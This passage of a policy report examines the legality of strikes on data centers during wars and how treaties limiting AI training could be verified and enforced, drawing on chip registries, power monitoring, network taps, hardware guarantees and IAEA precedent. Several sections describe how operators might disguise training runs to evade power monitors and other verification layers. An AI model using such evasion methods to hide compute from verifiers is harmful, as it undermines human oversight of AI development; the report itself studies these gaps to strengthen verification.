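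Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the attacks as part of a wider campaign to weaken the Russian economy. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of targeting law, rejects economic gain as a substitute for military advantage, so on his view that purpose would not be enough to justify the strikes. The United States also counts as lawful targets some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. A strike meant to slow Russian AI research in general would raise a similar problem, unless the attacker could connect the computers to current or planned military operations.

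*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions raised by both countries' attacks. *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026), published on the pro-Russian site ANNA News, reports that Milanovic and Schmitt found Ukraine's strikes may violate the law because Kyiv presented no evidence of military use. This is weak evidence of their view, since the site is partisan and the headline presents the possible violation as definite. The legality of a strike also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand rather than what it published afterwards. Ukraine may have had secret intelligence, but nobody else could check it.

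### What defenders owe their own civilians

An army that uses a civilian data center puts the center's other customers in danger. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) draws attention to the choices governments make in peacetime, because the location and protection of data centers may determine how much risk civilians face in a war. The legal basis for this focus is a state's duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) examined this duty for digital infrastructure.

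According to Just Security, the safest course for an army is to stay out of civilian data centers. South Korea, for instance, keeps sensitive defense documents and operational plans in a separate military center, and a North Korean attack on that center in 2017 did not affect civilian services. An army that needs a commercial provider could ask for its own buildings, or for the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the US Defense Department. If separation is impossible, the army could at least avoid data centers that hospitals and banks depend on.

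Governments have wide latitude in interpreting "feasible." Israel argues that large cloud companies offer capabilities that government data centers can't match. Moffet and Travers respond that a state may not put a munitions factory in a residential area, and that by the same standard it should keep military computing physically separate from civilian data centers. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this separation, and whether the host state, the state that benefits or the cloud company should take the precautions. Even if the defender fails to take precautions, the attacker is still bound by its own duties.

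The question is harder when an army runs its software in a data center in a neutral country, whose government may not know about it. UNIDIR warns that the army's enemy might then feel compelled to attack the neutral country, which would widen the war.

### Courts, the Security Council and retaliation

The International Criminal Court can try individuals for attacks on civilian objects. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, a close precedent for attacks on data centers. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* describes a 2023 submission to the court's prosecutor, in which a human rights center at Berkeley asked for charges over five Russian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But the court has no police force and Russia does not recognize it, so the accused mainly risk arrest when they travel.

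The court could also judge only some of the 2026 attacks. Ukraine became a member in 2025, so prosecutors can charge Russians over strikes on Ukrainian data centers. But Ukraine declared when it joined that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years. Because Russia isn't a member, the court probably can't judge the Yandex strikes. Iran, Israel, the United States, the UAE and Bahrain haven't joined, so the court can't judge the attacks in the Gulf and Tehran unless a state where they took place accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case.

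The Security Council can also impose sanctions, but Russia and the United States can each veto them to protect themselves or their allies, however strong the evidence. Iran has no veto and depends on Russia or China to block measures against it. In practice, the Council could enforce the rule only against states that no permanent member is willing to protect.

Retaliation is the form of enforcement states have visibly used. Ukraine struck Yandex about two weeks after Russia's September 23 attack on Kyiv's internet, and probably did more harm than Russia had. DIESL explains that Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud companies in 2022, while Russia's data laws and Western sanctions had concentrated important services in a few domestic data centers. In the repeated game described in the previous section, such a quick and damaging response should discourage further breaches.

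But war differs from that game in three ways. States already at war have little cooperation left to withdraw. Attacking a civilian data center in retaliation also breaks the rule, so each side can treat the other's response as a new violation and respond again. Finally, outsiders cannot easily tell who broke the rule first.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States declare an attack on the assets of critical American companies to be an attack on the country itself, and respond to the first one with decisive force. This might deter a government at peace with the United States, but it would probably have done less to deter Iran in March, when American forces were already bombing it. The policy would also protect American property whether or not an army was using it, so it would defend one country's companies rather than enforce a shared rule.

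### Special protection and a digital emblem

SMEX, a digital rights group, warns that the strikes on Amazon's sites could set a dangerous precedent. One response would be to give civilian data centers special legal protection, modeled on existing treaties. Additional Protocol I protects dams and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, from attacks that could cause severe civilian losses by releasing water or radiation. These sites can lose that protection if they give regular, significant and direct support to military operations. A 1999 protocol on cultural property gives "enhanced protection" to listed sites, provided the state that controls them declares that it won't use them for military purposes. A similar list of civilian data centers would give attackers clear notice of what to avoid.

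A digital emblem is a more limited idea. In 2022 the ICRC proposed a digital version of the red cross, a marker that hospitals and relief organizations could attach to their computer systems so that military hackers would recognize and avoid them. It would make existing legal protection visible without adding any. It wouldn't cover ordinary cloud customers or stop a drone, but it could warn someone planning a strike that a building held hospital systems, so the planner could no longer claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable.

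Shared military use undermines both ideas. A state can't honestly declare a data center civilian if its army rents servers there, and the hospital's emblem doesn't protect the army's machines in the same building. Demand for such sharing is also growing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify and rank roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. UNIDIR thinks that only commercial cloud companies can currently handle computing on the scale modern armed forces need.

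Supporters of special protection can reply that armies could use separate buildings, and some already do. American rules generally require cloud contractors to store Defense Department data in the United States or on the department's own premises. Companies can help by refusing military customers at protected sites. Providers can shut out military customers, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services. Separation is harder for AI systems that must respond very quickly, because armies want to run those close to the fighting.

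Separation also has a military disadvantage. An army that leaves a shared building loses the cover of its civilian neighbors, and any data center missing from the list of protected sites becomes a likely target. Both sides would therefore be tempted to hide some military work at protected sites, and a side that suspected this might attack them anyway. UNIDIR suggests discussing the protection of dual-use infrastructure in a new UN forum on digital security, which could produce voluntary norms. For rivals to rely on a list, someone would have to confirm that no army was using the listed buildings, without exposing what civilian users such as hospitals and banks were doing there.

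## Can technical verification take the place of trust?

Verification means checking whether a party follows a rule without relying on its word. Under a limit on AI training, rivals would have to check where the AI chips are, whether a known data center is conducting a forbidden training run, and whether reported test results come from the model in question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China might do this. They think verification is probably feasible if governments want it enough to let inspectors into data centers, although most technical methods still need years of research.

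All three checks rely on compute. The main reason, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that developers can't build advanced AI without a great deal of compute, and governments can control where the hardware goes or change how it works.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would list who owns each chip and where it is. Officials would follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data center. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work because the industry depends on so few companies: TSMC for fabrication, three firms for high-bandwidth memory, and ASML for the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

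Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, but perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

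Someone also has to confirm that the entries are true. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. But the answer proves nothing if someone has extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses checks that could be in place in about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The US export control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out.

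Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. Some treaties let a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but Uppsala University (2026) points out that states tend not to demand one when a great power protects the suspect. It proposes triggering inspections automatically when data on power grids, chip exports or cloud use look abnormal. No government would then have to make an accusation, but inspectors would still need the suspect to let them in.

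### How small an error could hide a training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the level above which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report their models. Suppose also that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

- One chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
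- Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10^21.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chips.

In a registry of 3 million chips, a 1% error is 30,000 chips, which is enough to hide the whole forbidden run. Those chips might be missing from the registry, or they might be registered but their use unexplained. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to address the second problem. Each data center records its chips' work, and the verifier checks that the unexplained time is too short for a violation. The registered chips have 7.2 billion chip-hours available in 100 days, and the forbidden run needs about 69 million, or just under 1%.

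The required accuracy depends heavily on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations:

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of a 3-million-chip registry | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 289,000 | 9.6% | 290 MW |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 1% | 29 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.1% | 3 MW |
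| 10^24 | 290 | 0.01% | 0.3 MW |

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission, but mainly for sites large enough to host the runs in the first two rows. A site of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 MW the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole site fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

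Electricity records can also reveal a large, constant load if the utility cooperates, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers are above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

These figures assume nobody is hiding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state hides them, though the largest would be difficult to hide. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. A limit would have to fall over time to have the same effect, which would move it down the table.

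### What power readings reveal

Checking a known site is easier, because the verifier can install equipment there. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The site's power draw rises and falls with the cycle, so a meter on the main supply can detect it without touching the chips.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to test whether a data center's power use can reveal AI training. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute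 to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method at a real data center, where other equipment with a similar power pattern could trigger false alarms.

Measurements on real hardware exist for only one chip, an Nvidia H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current probe on the chip's power supply and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work, to flag anything else. In results from November, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. This one learns only from permitted work, but if the operator corrupts the recording of that work, it can miss hidden training without giving any sign of a problem.

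The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 3 million chips would raise about 340,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a verifier would still have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Power readings are much less informative about how much computing took place, because the operator controls settings that change the energy used per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power data alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) A schedule designed to evade power monitoring could hide at least 41%.

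The bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions. This bound is still too loose for the example above. If an operator could exploit the same margin on all 3 million chips, it could hide about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, enough for fifteen forbidden runs.

### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable. Taps on every link between a data center and the outside world could record everything that goes in and out, but no operator would hand over its customers' data or its models to a rival.

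The tap could instead send the verifier only hashes, while the operator keeps the data. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers rerun the work and compare the results. The verifier learns only whether the results match, which is how the designers hope to escape the transparency–security trade-off.

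Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway device for the first step. Simple optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device has not been built, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of forbidden work out of the data center, not to stop the work itself, so guards and sensors would also have to make sure that nothing leaves by another route.

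Random sampling reduces how much work a verifier has to rerun. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 1% are false, as in the example, 300 checks give a 95% chance, and when 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of records. Cankaya bases a whole system on this principle in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. But sampling can't find undeclared chips, since their work leaves no record to sample.

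Recomputation also has to give exactly the same answer, or an operator could hide information in the differences. This seemed impractical because chips round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the output of language models exactly by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. The demonstration covers running models, not training them.

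Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method, which is to slow the network connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to other groups can still run a model that answers users' questions, but it can't efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

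### Testing a model without seeing it

Suppose a government reports that, in every test, a model was unable to help someone build a biological weapon. A rival needs to know that the tested model is the one now in service, but the developer won't hand it over.

Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can run code approved by both sides while hiding each side's data from the other. The verifier could run the tests there and confirm that the model matches the one in service. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from several organizations.

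Those participants were willing partners, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. The science of testing AI models is also young, so even an authentic report that a model passed may be weak evidence that it is safe.

### A trusted third party inside the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that the major powers would trust any institution to see everything and report only whether each side complied, and propose hardware that could do the job instead. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would work as follows:

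1. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
3. The guarantee processors in a data center combine their records into a signed statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train", without giving the exact number or any details of the model.
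4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys needed to sign such statements. It could also destroy the chip.

In the simpler version, the device only reports. The owner can run anything, but can't produce a valid statement of compliance after breaking the rule. Other governments then have to decide how to respond.

The second version blocks forbidden work. The chip might stop a training run at the limit, or require several states to approve going further. If blocking worked perfectly, a cheater would gain nothing, so rivals wouldn't need patience or the will to retaliate. Petrie and colleagues see this as a way to deal with terrorists who don't fear punishment and powerful states that can resist it.

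Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might stop the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. Anyone able to withhold that update could shut down a rival's AI, including systems that its hospitals and armed forces depend on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

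*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers giving a group of states joint control over updates, by consensus or by a large majority. A basic set of rules would remain in force if they disagreed. But if each major power has a veto, any one of them can stop the others from tightening a rule that has become too weak. Rivals would probably find the reporting version easier to accept, because a state would lose its proof of compliance in a quarrel over updates, rather than its computing.

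Rival states would also have to agree on a design. Adapting commercial security chips would be quickest, but manufacturers rush those chips to market and rarely plan for attacks by states. A joint design would take longer because each side would have to justify every choice, to make it hard for anyone to insert a deliberate flaw. In the least cooperative option, each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

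Under the proposal, representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and laboratories would closely examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With the 29,000 chips in the example, it would almost certainly include one, although the testers would still have to recognize the flaw. Even a small number can be dangerous, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

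Cankaya thinks finding a chip that both rivals trust should be a much lower priority for researchers. A factory can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. With taps and recomputation, each side can rely on its own computers instead.

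FlexHEGs would give a closer view of what a chip is doing, but millions of chips without them are already in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### How six layers combine

Baker and colleagues organize the main verification methods into six layers. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, network taps, and recomputation combined with sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

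Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology and can in principle reveal any kind of breach, including a hidden site. But a government may need only a few loyal people to keep a secret, and smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but outsiders have trouble checking the agencies' findings.

If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a breach, only one breach in 64 would escape all six. With only the three human layers, one in eight would escape. The real layers are not fully independent, because a small, loyal team could defeat all three human layers together. Sensors and taps also work only at sites where they have been installed. At an undeclared data center, detection would depend mainly on chip tracking, intelligence, satellites and informants, so the fewest layers overlap where Koopmanschap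 and Barten expect verification to fail first.

### What is ready in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in AI development (Nolan, 2026). The signatories said these tools were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Engineers have started to build some verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures too. Both accounts come from the builders themselves, and both projects are tiny compared with a site that has hundreds of thousands of chips.

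| Layer | Furthest stage so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Commercial versions in use; flexHEGs for treaties only on paper | A device that rivals trust |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps in use; pilot for AI on one rack | A built and tested treaty-grade gateway |
| Sensors and recomputation | Current probe tested on one H200; exact recomputation shown in software | A trial at a working data center |
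| Whistleblower programs | Could start with little preparation | Protection from governments that punish informants |
| Interviews | Could start with little preparation | A reliable way to recognize lies |
| National intelligence | In use | Evidence that other states can check |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds them feasible in principle but at very different stages of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. They would need special monitoring hardware and at least one data center that both sides had checked. An agreement signed today would have to rely mostly on chip counts, site visits, satellites and informants. These methods could support a high limit, such as 10^27 operations, much better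 than a low one.

### After a breach comes to light

Even good equipment will produce ambiguous results. If a recomputed answer doesn't match its hash, the operator may have cheated, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya points out that operators have little to fear if they can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on an investigation to determine whether a mismatch was accidental or deliberate. Cankaya leaves the procedure open because it is partly a political question.

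Koopmanschap and Barten likewise don't specify what should follow detection, nor do they explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Cankaya takes from cryptography the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. Sensors, taps and inspectors can raise the probability, but governments or companies have to impose the penalty.

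## Could an international body or a US–China agreement hold the authority?

When a monitoring system reports a breach, someone has to decide what the report means and penalize the violator. The usual model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI called for a similar agency for the most powerful AI systems, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea. The United States and China could also try to hold each other to rules directly. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and announced several commitments on AI.

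### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Enforcement against those other members has five steps:

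1. The government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves.
2. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras.
3. If something doesn't add up, the agency asks for an explanation. It can also request a "special inspection" of a place the government never declared.
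4. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, votes on whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement.
5. The Board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, which can order all UN members to impose sanctions. That takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the same five nuclear powers.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has few penalties of its own. It can end technical assistance and suspend a country's rights as a member, but a government determined to build a bomb can do without both.

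Nuclear inspectors time their visits by how fast a country could build a weapon. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use, and within about three months if it is still inside spent fuel. An AI agency would find this harder to copy because a cheater could shorten a training run by using more chips. In the earlier example, a forbidden run of 10^26 operations took 29,000 chips 100 days, so a monthly check would catch it about a third of the way through, but with 96,000 chips the run would finish within the month.

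IAEA inspectors originally looked mostly at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program alongside the one they were inspecting. In response, the agency's members drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each government can choose whether to accept it. An AI agency would face the same problem with undeclared data centers.

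### Where the chain held and where it broke

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single batch, but inspectors' samples indicated several batches. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board found it in violation on April 1, so detecting and judging the violation had taken about a year.

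The Security Council then did very little. China opposed sanctions, and in May 1993 the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on the plutonium program directly with North Korea, and the freeze lasted until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear program only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding. It tightened them several times until 2017, but in 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures. By 2024 Russia was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and that year it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked sanctions violations.

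The Iranian case went better for a while. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002, and inspectors then documented years of undeclared work. The Board found a violation in 2005 and referred Iran to the Council in 2006. Russia and China voted for four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, while the United States and Europe added tougher measures of their own against Iranian banks and oil. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium, remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

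President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 anyway. No international body had the power to penalize Washington, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, American bombers hit the main enrichment sites soon afterwards, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attack began. Inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

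These delays weaken deterrence. If each round of the earlier repeated game lasts a year, a four-year delay, roughly Iran's, raises the lowest δ at which a state complies from 0.5 to 0.84, and North Korea's thirteen-year delay raises it to 0.95. This is only a rough illustration, because both countries were under other pressure in the meantime.

The 2015 deal also contained a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could no longer use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions legally returned a month later. Russia and China declared the step invalid and said they wouldn't apply the sanctions. The voting rule made it possible to reimpose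 sanctions despite their opposition, but governments still had to carry them out.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

American officials saw the veto problem before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In March 1946, a group of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspecting national nuclear programs would not work, because the same plants could supply both power stations and bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge its purpose.

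The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on warning time rather than punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would notice at once and could use the plants on their own territory to respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June, and Baruch added penalties for violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the delegates. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The United States could usually count on a majority in the UN at the time, so without the veto an American-led majority could have authorized punishment, perhaps even war, against Moscow. Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen the original report, thought the demand was provocative and pointless, because no voting rule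 could make a great power submit to punishment.

The order of steps was just as contentious. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to surveys and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons until the controls were working. Moscow proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first, then working out the controls. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949.

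Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan would have succeeded without its clause on the veto. Stalin already had a crash program to build the bomb and strong reasons to keep foreigners out, so the veto may have been only the easiest objection to raise. The dispute over whether inspections should come first would recur with AI. A freeze that began before inspectors had counted every chip would favor the country with more hidden hardware, but inspecting before a freeze would require the country that is behind to admit inspectors while its rival stayed ahead.

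### Inspectors for everyone else

When governments agreed on compulsory inspections in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers exempted themselves. All five now accept some safeguards voluntarily, but they choose which civilian sites to list, and the IAEA inspects only a few of those. The United States made its offer in 1967, largely because West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The United States excludes anything directly connected with its national security, and China's agreement covers only the sites that China offers. India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty.

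An AI agency built on this pattern would exempt most of the computing power it needed to inspect, since roughly 82% of the AI compute that has entered service since 2022 is in the United States or China. The main aim of nuclear controls was to stop more countries from getting weapons, so a system that exempted the first five nuclear states could still achieve a good deal. A limit on AI training that exempted the two leaders would mostly restrain countries that can't yet reach the limit.

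Suppose the two leaders did join, and the agency's inspectors caught one of them carrying out the forbidden training run. A majority of the agency's board could vote to report it to the Security Council, where the accused could veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes imposing sanctions. Even without the veto, sanctions would require other countries to cut off trade with one of the world's two largest economies, at great cost to themselves.

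The agency could still be useful. If it made a credible finding of a violation, the rival would know it was time to retaliate, and the finding would be harder to dismiss than an accusation from the rival's own spies. In Iran's case, years of IAEA reports helped persuade Russia and China to vote for sanctions. But the finding would be convincing only if both powers had let the inspectors in.

### What governments have proposed for AI

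In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call for stronger controls on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the effort. According to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), the signatories want developers to test models before release and submit them to independent evaluation, and governments to adopt common standards and report incidents. They also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

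The signatories' institution would cover rule-making and much of detection. Convening states is far weaker than sanctioning them, but a meeting triggered by a threshold agreed in advance would at least spare any one government from making the first accusation. The signatories' main difficulty is leverage, because they are mostly European and the European Union has little AI compute. Their institution could verify little about the largest training runs unless Washington and Beijing cooperated.

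In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, while the Dialogue has meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data center or punish anyone, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. Even so, when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, China voted in favor and the United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach.

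China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November, when it was still only a proposal. Chinese officials said the organization would share the benefits of AI, help developing countries catch up, and coordinate rules and technical standards, but they did not include inspections or penalties among its tasks. Such a body might give China more say over standards and win it support from countries with little compute, but it would not constrain what Chinese or American companies train.

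### A network in place of an overseer

Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, supports the Finnish–Norwegian demands for testing but doubts that a new central institution is the right way to meet them. No single organization runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks and devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Each has a narrow job, and they work together through common procedures.

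Komaitis's best example comes from internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination center followed, but it never became a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 they created a forum, FIRST, to share information. He wants the same for AI, with many national and regional institutes that test models, investigate incidents and check companies' claims. Shared standards would make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle confidential access to models.

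A network like this has advantages between rivals. Neither Washington nor Beijing could disable it by vetoing one decision or winning over one director. An accused government would also find it harder to dismiss a result as a rival's propaganda if institutes in several countries had reproduced it. And the network could start small, with whichever countries were willing.

Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet, and he doesn't propose copying the internet's institutions exactly. A deeper difference is the incentive to cheat. Internet standards largely enforce themselves, because a company that ignores them ends up with equipment that won't work with anyone else's. But a country that secretly exceeds a limit on AI training may gain an advantage, so the limit needs a penalty that a network of testers can't supply.

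Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its role was to keep the internet working and that it had no mandate to impose sanctions. The decision was probably right for the internet, because countries that feared losing their domains would have reason to build separate systems. But it means that a network trusted by both sides may have to stay out of punishment. The institutes could detect breaches and help judge them if governments and companies gave them access, but governments would have to act on the findings.

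### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

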